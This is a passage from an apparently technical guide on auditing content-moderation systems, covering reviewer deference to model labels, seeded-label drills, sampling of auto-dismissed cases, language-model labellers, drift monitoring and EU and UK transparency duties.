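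*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with wildlife photographs. Its model, which detects animals in pictures from the Serengeti, was 97.8% accurate on the pictures it kept and 57.7% accurate on those it passed to people. The researchers gave 198 participants 80 of the passed-on pictures, chosen so that the model was right on half. Seeing the model's prediction, with no other message, raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

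By the formula above, the break-even accuracy is 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 5.1), or 63%. The model's accuracy on passed-on pictures was below that, so showing its predictions on them would have done slight harm. Participants and the model tended to have difficulty with the same pictures, and participants followed the model's predictions more when they were less confident. These tendencies are plausible in content review, where an unfamiliar slang term can confuse both the model and the reviewer.

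### What reviewers see when the label is missing

Reviewers may treat a missing label as a signal. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. When the AI withheld a prediction, usually a wrong one, the screen displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The clinicians then failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a patient might or might not have the condition when a prediction was withheld, but some may still have assumed that the patient didn't. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed.

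Bondi and colleagues found that a similar message improved accuracy. Participants told only that the model had deferred were right on 61.9% of pictures, compared with 58.4% for those told nothing. Those who knew of the deferral may have concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture.

If reviewers take a missing label to mean "harmless", the test will understate deference. In the example, this could lower the catch rate in the hidden arm from 70% to 60%. The measured fall would then be 15 points instead of 25, and the apparent break-even accuracy would be 68% instead of 78%. A platform can tell reviewers that it hides labels at random and that a blank means nothing, but reviewers who know about the test may take more care. Hiding labels for whole shifts makes individual blanks less noticeable, although comparing shifts needs more data than comparing cases.

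The system also has to hide other hints, such as the queue name and highlighted passages, or the test will measure only the effect of removing one of them.

### When habits change during the test

Reviewers who see labels every day may come to trust them more, or learn to ignore them. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. The usual design, which randomises each decision separately, can bias the result because a reviewer's habits depend on the labels they saw on earlier cases.

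In one of their mathematical models of growing automation bias, a reviewer becomes more likely to agree with a visible label as the share of recent cases with labels rises. If constant exposure would eventually add 20 percentage points to agreement, a test that hides half the labels would let only 10 points build up, while one that hides a tenth would let 18 build up. In the long run, the share of this increase that the test misses equals the share of labels it hides, which is a good reason to hide only about 10%.

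Reviewers who have relied on labels for months may have become worse at working without them, and hiding only a few labels doesn't correct for this. Their catch rate on cases with hidden labels would then be lower than that of reviewers who had never used labels, so the test would again understate how much the labels had lowered catch rates.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design, called a stepped double wedge, that can detect this. One group of reviewers always sees labels, a second never does, a third starts seeing them at staggered dates, and a fourth stops at staggered dates. Comparing reviewers who have just started seeing labels with those who never have gives the immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with those who have just started shows the effect of habit, and comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started shows whether reviewers have lost or gained skill.

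The design needs many reviewers. In the researchers' simulations of growing automation bias, with a habit effect of 20 points, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision once there were about 175 decision-makers. With a 10-point effect, it needed about 833 decision-makers. A smaller platform could hide a tenth of labels at random and keep one group of reviewers who never see any labels.

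Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out whether a benefit is fading because people rely on the algorithm too much or have begun to ignore it. In a review queue with blind reference labels, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate can often show which is happening. Both fall as reviewers rely on the model more and rise as they disregard it more.

### How many cases the test needs

Only cases the model gets wrong count toward the catch rate, so the number of model errors determines the sample size. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 45% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 60 model errors per arm. If the model is wrong on 10% of cases, that means about 600 cases per arm, or 1,200 expert labels in total. This sample is more than large enough to detect a fall in wrongful overrides from 10% to 3%, which takes about 200 correct model labels per arm.

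The sample must be much larger when the effect is smaller or the model makes fewer errors. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 360 errors per arm, or 3,600 cases at the same error rate. If the model is wrong on only 2% of cases, even the 25-point fall takes 3,000 cases per arm.

A queue that sends 3,200 cases a day to reviewers and hides a tenth of the labels would collect 600 hidden cases in two days. It is better to spread the sample over several weeks and many reviewers, so that one unusual day or one careless reviewer cannot determine the result. The main cost is the experts' time.

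Mistakes by the experts can make deference look smaller. If they were wrong on 5% of cases at random, a sample of 600 with 60 real model errors would appear to contain 84, because the experts would overlook 3 real errors and mark 27 correct labels as wrong. Reviewers who rightly agreed with the model in those 27 cases would seem to have missed an error. The measured catch rate would be about 51% with the label hidden and 32% with it shown, so the gap would shrink from 25 points to 19. Having another expert judge the 84 apparent errors blind would remove most of the false ones. The corrected sample could be used to estimate catch rates but not the model's error rate, because nobody would have rechecked the cases where the experts agreed with the model's label.

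### Recording a decision before the label appears

The hidden-label test shows the average effect of a label but not which decisions it changed. To see those, a platform can ask reviewers to enter a decision, then show the label and let them reconsider. The switch rate is how often the label changes a decision that differed from it:

switch rate = decisions changed to match the label ÷ initial decisions that differed from the label

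*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the switch fraction. The measure excludes cases where the reviewer's first decision already matched the label because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from those cases.

In the example, reviewers working alone would disagree with the model on 160 of 1,000 cases. If seeing the model's label never moves reviewers away from it, they would switch to it on 88 of these cases (55%). That rate alone doesn't show whether switching helped. Reviewers would abandon 25 of the 70 decisions they had got right (36%) and 63 of the 90 they had got wrong (70%).

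*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares these two rates by their ratio. Here the ratio is about two, so reviewers would be about twice as likely to defer to a correct label as to a wrong one. A ratio of one would mean that they couldn't tell correct labels from wrong ones.

Researchers disagree on how to classify some cases. When a person and the AI both start out wrong and the person then finds the right answer, one approach described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts this as appropriate reliance, while another leaves it out. A platform can avoid the dispute by publishing the number of cases for each combination of initial decision, label and final decision.

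Reviewers who know a label is coming may enter their first decision carelessly, which would distort the switch rate and make the label seem more helpful than it is. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's own predictions as a baseline for judging how well they do with AI, so careless first decisions would distort that comparison too. The hidden-label test avoids this problem because the decision on each hidden case is final.

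### Seeding wrong labels

Some errors are too rare for a random test. If the model wrongly clears one credible threat a week, a platform would need more than a year to collect 60 such errors. Instead, the platform can attach wrong labels to posts whose correct labels are known and place those posts in the queue.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose this method for professions such as medicine and law. They call it a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. They report no trial showing that drills reduce errors.

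The measured catch rate depends largely on which errors are planted in the queue. Reviewers can easily catch an obvious threat labeled "harmless", so a test made of such posts would overstate the rate. The best posts to plant are probably ones the model really did get wrong, with their original labels. If there are too few of these, a platform could instruct a language model to write a convincing case for the wrong answer. Hunter and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, which then gave a false answer to a medical question along with a plausible explanation.

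A reviewer who accepts a wrong seeded label might have made the same mistake alone, so acceptance doesn't prove deference. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better without it. To test for that, the platform should show each seeded post to some reviewers with the wrong label and to others with no label. The difference between the two groups' catch rates is the effect of the label.

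Seeds are also a poor way to judge individual reviewers, because each person sees so few. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors has a 15% chance of catching five or fewer out of ten. One who normally catches 45% has a 26% chance of catching six or more. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple warning and moving to training if the problem continues, but a platform would do better to use the results to change the tool or the time targets for everyone.

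#### Protecting users and reviewers

In a live test with false labels, a reviewer who accepts a wrong label might remove a user's harmless post or leave a threat online. The platform can prevent this by using copies of posts that experts have already ruled on and by disconnecting the copies from enforcement. A decision on a copy should not remove anything, add a strike to an account, notify a user or enter the training data. The system should also intercept escalations, because a reviewer who correctly escalates a copied threat might otherwise send the police to someone's home.

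Seeds take up reviewing time, so the platform should pause seeding during emergencies. Hunter and colleagues argue that some settings are too dangerous for any live drill and need a separate training environment. Queues for suicide threats and child abuse would be sensible candidates for one.

The method also involves deceiving reviewers, who may feel tricked by their employer. Telling them in advance that some labels will be deliberately wrong, without saying which, makes the test fairer but may make them more careful. Hunter and colleagues recommend monitoring morale and explaining each drill afterwards. They also warn that people may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice, which would appear in a review queue as a rise in wrongful overrides.

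Frequent seeding can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The reviewer in the earlier example sees 500 labels a day, of which about ten are real errors. Ten seeds a day would double the number of errors and might make the reviewer more suspicious of the model. One seed a day per reviewer would add little, and a team of 40 would still review 60 seeds in a day and a half.

The evaluator can check whether reviewers recognise the seeds by comparing the catch rate on seeds with the rate on similar natural errors from the same weeks. If reviewers catch 85% of the seeds but only 45% of the natural errors, they have probably learned to spot the seeds, or the seeds are too easy. In either case, the 85% is a poor estimate of how often reviewers catch errors in the live queue.

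### Cheap warning signs

Between tests, a platform can look for signs of deference in data it already has. Checking for these signs requires no expert labels but produces many false alarms.

Very fast agreements are the most obvious sign of deference. A reviewer who accepts a "harmless" label on a three-minute video after four seconds can't have watched it. But many posts take only a few seconds to judge properly, and a good label should save some time, so the fair comparison is with the hidden arm. If 5% of decisions on short posts take under three seconds there and 15% do when reviewers see the label, the label probably accounts for the difference, although the additional fast decisions may still be correct.

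In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their answer was right or wrong, so speed was a poor guide to individual errors. After adjusting for other factors, people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones. A platform that told its fastest reviewers to slow down might therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

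Long runs of agreement are even less informative when the model is accurate. If the model is wrong on 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of agreeing with it on every case in a given run of 100. With 500 cases a day, such runs will be common.

A falling override rate deserves more attention if the model hasn't improved. But a fall can be good or bad, because overrides include both caught errors and wrongful overrides. In the example, reviewers override 160 labels per 1,000 when they can't see the labels. Suppose that figure falls to 97 after the platform starts showing them. Reviewers might still be catching 70 errors while making only 27 wrongful overrides, which would be a clear improvement. Or they might be catching 45 errors and making 52 wrongful overrides. An easier mix of cases or a clearer policy could also lower the rate.

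This sign also depends on an independent measure of the model's quality. If the platform scores the model against decisions by reviewers who see its labels, growing deference will make the model seem to improve, and the fall in overrides will look justified. These signs are therefore a reason to run a hidden-label test early, but not to discipline anyone.

### How accepted errors return as training data

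When reviewers' decisions train the next model, showing reviewers the current model's label puts more of its errors into the training data. In the example, 10,000 reviewed cases contain 1,000 model errors. Reviewers would repeat 300 of those errors without seeing the label and 550 when they can see it.

The same decisions give a misleading score if the platform uses them to test the model.

| Standard used to score the model | Measured accuracy |
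|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.0% |
| Decisions by reviewers who can't see the label | 84.0% |
| Decisions by reviewers who can see the label | 92.8% |

If the catch rate later fell from 45% to 30%, the model's measured accuracy would rise to 94.3% without any change to the model. A platform might respond by letting the model decide more cases without human review.

Training on these decisions can also make a particular error permanent. For example, the model might label a new slang term for a threat as harmless. If reviewers working without labels catch 70% of these posts, most of the training examples will be correct and the next model can learn the term. If visible labels reduce the catch rate to 45%, most of the examples will be wrongly marked harmless. When the catch rate for a repeated error like this is below 50%, retraining can reinforce the error. The next model may then make the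 same mistake with more confidence and dismiss such posts before any reviewer sees them.

Retraining on assisted decisions can still improve a model. Deodhar and colleagues used their reviewers' labels to retrain the models that produced the hints. Over three months, a combined measure of precision and recall rose by 5% to 9% in three policy areas, while labelled violations grew by 12% to 13%. They tested the models on labels that people had made without the ready-made segments, so reviewers who merely accepted those segments could not have inflated the result.

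A platform can keep the same protection by recording, with each decision, whether the reviewer saw a label and which version of the model produced it. It can then test new models only against blind decisions, preferably ones that experts have checked. It can also train models on blind decisions, as long as it never tests on the same cases. If blind and assisted decisions disagree on a particular kind of post, experts should settle the answer before the platform trains the next model on either set.

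## Auditing the cases the model settles alone

Hiding the model's labels can show how they influence reviewers, but only on cases that reach a reviewer. In the first triage example, the model wrongly dismissed 30 violations among 10,000 reported posts. A real platform wouldn't know about those 30, because its records wouldn't distinguish them from the other 5,970 dismissals.

A platform that labels only the posts the model forwards can't count the violations the model dismissed, so it can't calculate recall. If the model began to dismiss 100 more violations a day, the queue would seem to improve, because the backlog would shrink and the queue's records wouldn't show the errors. Users report some dismissed posts again, but these are probably the posts that the most people saw, so they aren't a representative sample of the violations the model missed.

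### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Their usual check is an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for this kind of work, defines it as a random sample of all the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample, called elusion, estimates the share among all those documents.

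A platform can run the same test on the cases its model closed:

1. When the model closes a case, the system saves a copy of the post and its context, in case the author later deletes it.
2. The evaluator draws random samples from the auto-dismissed and auto-actioned piles and records each case's chance of selection.
3. People label the sampled cases blind, mixed with cases from the human queue so that they can't guess the model's decision.
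4. The evaluator weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The last step gives the estimator:

estimated violations missed = sum, over the violations in the dismissed sample, of 1 ÷ (chance of selection)

Suppose reviewers find 10,000 violations in a platform's queue in one month, and the model dismisses 1,000,000 other cases. The evaluator samples 3,000 of the dismissed cases and finds 6 violations. Each case had a 0.3% chance of being sampled, so each violation found represents about 333 violations. The model therefore missed about 2,000 violations, and recall is 10,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 83%.

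However, an estimate based on a count of 6 is imprecise. The 95% interval for the count runs from about 2.2 to 13.1, which corresponds to between 730 and 4,350 missed violations and recall between about 70% and 93%.

The sample of auto-actioned cases works the same way. If the model also removed 5,000 posts on its own, and 450 of a sample of 500 were violations, it made about 4,500 correct removals and 500 wrongful ones. Adding the 4,500 to both the numerator and the denominator of recall raises the figure for the whole system to 88%.

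Labelling errors affect this estimate too. If labellers wrongly flag one harmless post in 1,000, about three of the six apparent violations will be harmless, so experts should recheck those six and some of the cleared posts. If the labellers noticed only 80% of violations, the model actually missed 2,500.

An elusion sample also doesn't measure mistakes made in the review queue. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that using this sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents people have reviewed. Suppose 1,000 of the queue's 10,000 "violations" were harmless and reviewers wrongly cleared 1,500 real ones. Reviewers then caught 9,000 of 12,500 violations, and recall falls from 83% to 72%.

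### How large a sample

Many lawyers use a sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation". Two percent of 1,000,000 dismissed cases would be 20,000 violations, twice as many as the queue found. The 2-point margin is the worst case, when half the dismissed cases are violations. The interval is much narrower when violations are rare, but it can still be very wide compared with the number of violations.

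In a dispute with O2COOL, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had discarded and found two that were relevant, according to a court decision published by FindLaw. That implies about 490 relevant documents among all the discarded documents, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the company had already handed over.

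Stratifying by the model's score gives a better estimate for the same amount of labelling. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 missed violations are among the 50,000 dismissed cases that scored just below the threshold.

| Dismissed cases | Number | Violations | Simple sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 1,500 | 150 | 850 |
| Lower scores | 950,000 | 500 | 2,850 | 2,150 |

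The simple sample would contain about 6 violations and the stratified one about 27. After weighting, the standard error of the estimate is about 550 missed violations with the stratified sample, down from about 820 with the simple one. A simple sample would need about 6,500 cases to match that.

Most of the stratified sample still comes from the lower scores, where each violation found represents about 440. Most of the misses are near the threshold, but an evaluator who checked only the cases there would estimate recall at 87% and never see the 500 violations that the model rated most likely to be harmless, such as threats that use new slang.

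### What finding no violations proves

If a random sample of n cases contains no violations, the 95% upper limit on the share of violations in the whole pile is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). When the true share is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

In the example, finding no violations in 3,000 cases would mean that the model probably missed no more than 1,000, so recall would probably be at least 91%. The model could still have missed some violations. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) makes the same point about "accept-on-zero" tests, in which lawyers choose the highest elusion they can tolerate, calculate the sample size and pass the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents.

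Such tests need large samples when the standard is high. Showing that recall is at least 99% would require reviewing about 30,000 dismissed cases and finding no violations. A model that had missed only 10 violations in the million would still fail this test about a quarter of the time.

Repeating a test until it passes makes the result unreliable. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which lawyers use a failed sample as training data, continue the search and then test again. The process tends to stop when a sample looks too good. A model that misses 1,000 violations in every million dismissals has a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000 cases. If the platform tests it ten times without improving it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. A platform should therefore report every test it ran, including the failures.

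### An outside audit of Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely run such an audit because they can't see what a platform left alone. The social network Bluesky is an exception because its posts and its moderation service's labels are public. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used this access to check the service's decisions in 2025.

The researchers drew 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful and 1,000 random posts from the whole network. Two of them judged each post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of posts, with a kappa of 0.80.

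In the labelled set, the researchers agreed with Bluesky's labels on 83.7% of posts, which is the labels' precision. In the random set, they judged 27 posts unsafe, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22.2%. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 11% to 41%, so recall was probably low, but the exact figure is very uncertain.

The precision figure shows why weighting matters. Singh and colleagues sampled about 111 posts from each of nine categories, although Bluesky had applied the "porn" label 7.4 million times and the "self-harm" label about 10,000 times. Equal samples are useful for comparing categories. Precision was 100% for "porn", 67% for "intolerant" and 51% for "rude". But equal samples give rare labels far too much influence on average precision. Weighting each category by its number of labels raises overall precision from 84% to about 95%.

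The low recall comes mostly from gaps in human moderation rather than from the automated system. Of the 27 unsafe posts, Bluesky had caught six of the ten in categories it labels mainly by machine, but none of the 17 that needed labels people usually apply. Moderators mostly see posts that users report, so nobody at Bluesky may ever have looked at those 17.

The researchers' standards may also have differed from Bluesky's. They disagreed with about half of its "rude" labels, so Bluesky's moderators might not have considered all 17 posts violations. The researchers judged replies without seeing the conversation, and they agreed with Bluesky on 71.5% of replies but 90.9% of original posts. If the researchers knew which set a post came from, they could have guessed Bluesky's decision, which would have raised the measured precision.

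Timing can distort such an audit too. Half of the "rude" labels came more than 8.4 days after the post, so an auditor who checked after a week would count many late labels as misses. An auditor who checked very late would instead lose deleted posts from the sample.

To find out why the automated system missed posts, Singh and colleagues searched 40 million unlabelled posts for the closest matches to 336 labelled images. They ran the matches through a public version of Bluesky's rules and examined the 289 that the rules didn't flag. Of these, 36 were unsafe. The image classifier had given 22 of them a relevant score just below the threshold. The other 14 scored highly only on features for which Bluesky had no rule.

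This search explains misses but can't measure how common they are. Singh and colleagues call the result, 10.7% of the 336 matches, a lower bound on lost recall, but it is a share of lookalike posts that the researchers selected, not of all violations. A platform could use such a search to decide which rules to fix and a random sample to estimate recall.

### Sampling by views and risk at Pinterest

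*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate prevalence, which includes views of violating content that the model dismissed or nobody reported.

The system gives each post its own chance of selection, in proportion to:

views × (risk score + a small constant)

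The constant allows even a post with a score near zero to enter the sample. Posts without a score receive a typical one. The risk score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models, but it affects only which posts enter the sample, not how the system labels them.

Weighting then removes the bias. Each sampled post gets a weight of roughly 1 ÷ its risk score. Views cancel out because they affect both a post's chance of selection and its importance in the estimate. Suppose a sample contains one violating post with a score of 0.5 and three harmless posts with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The violating post gets a weight of 2, and the harmless posts get weights of 2, 10 and 50. The estimated prevalence is 2 ÷ 64, or about 3%, although a quarter of the sampled posts are violations.

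When Pinterest used risk scores to choose its sample, it found 6 to 11 times as many violations as in a sample of the same size chosen by views alone. In a simulation, the scores made the interval around the estimate 46% narrower, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. But raising the scores to the fourth power, to favour risky posts even more, made the interval nearly three times as wide as with ordinary scores. A fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but a few low-scoring posts had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

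The method also works with an outdated risk model. In the simulation, a severely degraded score left the estimate almost unbiased but made the interval 63% wider. The same approach would work on auto-dismissed cases, where the evaluator could leave out views if the goal is to count missed posts.

### Language models as audit labellers

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled posts, guided by a policy description that experts have reviewed. Dobi and colleagues say this cuts the cost per label by about 95%, which makes daily measurement affordable. Before using the labels for a new policy, Pinterest compares the results with majority votes by three people and requires any difference to fall within a set tolerance. After launch, people check a random subsample every day, and the team periodically tests the model on new cases that experts have labelled.

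The researchers compared several models with a single trained reviewer in two policy areas. A majority vote of three model labels came within 1.8 points of the reviewer's F1 score in one area and 0.6 points in the other. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by about 3 points in both.

But the F1 score is a poor guide to choosing a labeller for rare violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher F1 score than the three-model vote in both areas, but it wrongly flagged 3 to 4 percentage points more harmless posts than the reviewer did. If only one post in 1,000 is a violation, even a much smaller increase would add more false alarms than there are violations. Harmless posts in a random sample are probably easier to judge than those in the test, but it still makes sense for Pinterest to tune its prompts to minimise false alarms first.

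Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected estimate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the model's false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the difference between the model and human labellers is large enough to look like a real trend. The first condition is hard to check. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the limit would be one false alarm in 10,000 harmless posts. By the rule of three, people would have to confirm about 30,000 harmless posts and find no false alarms among them to show that the model was below that limit.

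#### When related models triage and audit

An audit by a language model can be circular if the same model, or a closely related one, also did the triage. In the earlier example, the triage model missed 2,000 violations. If the auditing model tended to miss the same kinds of violation and found only a fifth of them (400), the audit would estimate recall at 96%, when the true figure is 83%. If it found 80% of them, the estimate would be 86%.

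Dobi and colleagues note that their labeller is independent of Pinterest's enforcement models, which reduces this risk. Meta may have used language models both to reduce nudity on Facebook and to measure the reduction, but its summary of results for early 2026 does not identify who or what labelled the samples. If related models did both jobs, any nudity they couldn't recognise would stay on the platform and be missing from the statistics. None of the studies described here measured how often related models share mistakes in content review.

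A small random sample of human labels can correct the model's errors, whatever their cause. The method is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

estimated share = share the model flags in the whole pile + (share people flag − share the model flags, both in the human-labelled sample)

Suppose the auditing model labels all 1,000,000 dismissed cases and flags 1,500, or 0.15%. People label a random 10,000 of these cases blind and find 20 violations. The model flagged 15 cases in this sample, of which 12 were violations and 3 were harmless. The correction is (20 − 15) ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. Adding it to the model's 0.15% gives an estimate of 0.20%, or 2,000 missed violations.

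The human labels alone would have given the same estimate, but with a standard error of about 450 violations. Adding the model's labels reduces this to about 330, because the uncertainty now depends on the 11 posts where people and the model disagreed rather than on the 20 violations. Reaching that precision without the model would take about 18,000 human labels.

If the auditing model shared the triage model's blind spots, it might find only 4 of the 20 violations and raise one false alarm. The correction would grow to 0.15%, and the estimate would still be 0.20%. The standard error would be about 410, hardly better than without the auditing model. With this method, shared blind spots therefore waste money but don't bias the estimate, as long as the sample people review is random and they can't see either model's label.

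A convenient set of test cases can't replace the random sample. Dobi and colleagues point out that a model may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed posts, so they select posts for human checking the same way they select the main sample.

### Languages and groups of users

An audit should also report results by language and user group. Pinterest's system stores how many of each sampled post's views came from each country and part of the site, so analysts can calculate prevalence for any country or part of the site without drawing a new sample. But a small group will still have very few violations in the sample. If 5% of the dismissed cases are in one language, a sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them. Even if missed violations were five times as common in that language as on average, there would be a 22% chance that the sample contained none in that language.

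The evaluator should therefore set a minimum sample for each important language and for groups of users, such as people who write in a dialect or have new accounts, and then weight the results to get the overall figure. For the user groups, the auto-actioned pile may matter more, because it shows whose harmless posts the model removes.

Comparing elusion between languages can mislead, because it depends on how many violations each language has in the first place.

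| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed cases | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Violations among them | 100 | 50 |
| Elusion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Violations caught | 500 | 50 |
| Recall | 83% | 50% |

The discard piles look equally clean, but the system misses half of all violations in Language B. The evaluator should compare recall, with intervals.

Differences in recall can come from the model or from the kinds of violation that occur in each language. Testing the model on the same content in both languages can help separate the two. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They translated 3,121 Wikipedia pages from English into Chinese and asked the DeepSeek chatbot to repeat them. They measured refusals, not triage decisions, but a platform could translate labelled posts in the same way. It would still need samples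 of original posts, because translation may lose slang and dialect.

### Drift alarms and repeat audits

A model that passed an audit in spring may perform worse by autumn because its supplier has updated it or because users have changed what they post. Different checks detect these two changes.

A platform can detect changes in its model by rerunning a fixed set of posts. Dai and colleagues sent the same pages to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models every two weeks. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more content related to Israel, and in early September, GPT-5 began to refuse content about medication abortion. New content could not explain the difference, because the pages had not changed. OpenAI had announced neither change. A platform that rents its triage model could be affected by such a change without knowing it, so it should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one.

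Replacing the auditing model can also look like a change in users' behaviour. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points above the single reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below it. If the reviewer's recall was 85%, switching from Gemini to Claude would reduce the number of violations found in the same content by about a fifth. Having both models label the same sample during a changeover would show this difference.

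Only fresh random samples can detect changes in what users post. User reports are a poor substitute, since Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Pinterest compares weekly averages and alerts a member of staff when the change is larger than the system can reliably detect:

smallest detectable change ≈ 0.76 × (half the width of the daily 95% interval ÷ prevalence)

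If prevalence is 0.10% and the daily interval is ±0.01 percentage points, the smallest detectable change is about 7.6% of the current level. At Pinterest, the smallest detectable change is typically 5% to 6.5%, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. The formula assumes that errors on different days are unrelated, so the smallest detectable change may be larger in practice.

After an alert, Pinterest relabels the same posts and sends experts the ones that most influence the estimate. It is especially suspicious of increases, because false positives push up the measured prevalence of rare violations. Meta reported that violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and attributed the rise to real-world events. Meta's explanation may well be right, but relabelling older posts with the current process would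 help rule out a change in labelling, as with the earlier nudity figures.

Human audits of the discard pile are much less sensitive to changes. If one month's sample of 3,000 contains 6 violations and the next month's contains 12, the difference could easily be chance. Detecting a doubling like this with 80% power takes about 12,000 cases in each month. A platform should therefore use human audits to estimate how much the model misses and rely on larger, cheaper samples for early warnings.

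| Check | What it can detect | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of labelled posts | Changes in the model or prompt | Weekly, and before every update |
| Large random sample with model labels | Changes in content or prevalence | Daily |
| Random sample of closed cases with blind human labels | Missed violations and wrongful removals | Continuously, with monthly or quarterly results |

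These frequencies are a judgement, since none of the studies tested how often to repeat an audit. Continuous sampling spreads the work and avoids judging the model on one unusual week. In the example, sampling 100 dismissed cases a day would supply the monthly sample of 3,000. If two people each spend 30 seconds labelling every case, that takes 50 hours a month in total. Results from several months can be pooled to narrow the interval, but the platform should start a new estimate whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the policy.

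## What platforms publish and what the law requires

Outsiders who can't sample a platform's closed cases have to rely on what it publishes. In the European Union, the law now requires much of this information, mainly through the *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The DSA's duties are strictest for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Duties in the EU and the UK

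| DSA provision | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(e) | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation |
| Article 20(6) | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and not leave them solely to automated means |
| Article 37 (very large platforms) | Undergo an independent audit at least once a year |
| Article 42 (very large platforms) | Report every six months, with accuracy figures by official EU language and the number and language skills of moderators |

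Article 15 uses the phrase "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later introduced a common reporting template. The first reports to use it came out in February 2026, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

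Zornetta (2026) calls the audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify platforms' disclosures. Platforms must publish each audit report within three months of receiving it. *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, compared the audits and found that results were steadily improving, but that content moderation and transparency reporting were still weak points. An auditor could draw the random samples of closed cases described in the previous section, but could also confirm that a platform had reported its accuracy in the right format without learning much about its errors.

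In the UK, the regulator Ofcom has issued a code of practice on illegal content under the Online Safety Act. It recommends that large or riskier services set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and monitor their performance against them. It also recommends that services prioritise content for review according to how widely it is spreading, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is to be illegal. Ofcom lets each service choose its own target levels, so two services could meet their accuracy targets with very different error rates. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed wider use of automated detection where the technology is accurate, effective and free from bias.

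### What the EU template leaves open

For each automated system, EU platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", and justify their choice of indicator. The template's instructions for these three rows contain no formulas. This matters most for recall, because a platform can't tell which violations a system missed by looking only at removed content. It has to choose a wider set of cases, and its recall depends on that choice. Accuracy also depends on which cases are included, and equals precision if a platform calculates it only on removed content.

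The template also has no row for wrongful dismissals. Platforms must count the notices of illegal content they process solely by automated means, but not the ones they wrongly reject. Ordinary reports that a post breaks the platform's own rules don't appear if the model dismisses them. In the first triage example, the 20 wrongful removals would affect the published figures, while the 30 wrongly dismissed violations might not.

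Platforms must also report the median time from receiving a notice to acting on it, but they can leave out notices they decided not to act on. A platform that removes illegal posts within ten hours and takes a week to reject other notices could report a median of ten hours.

### Error rates with the same name

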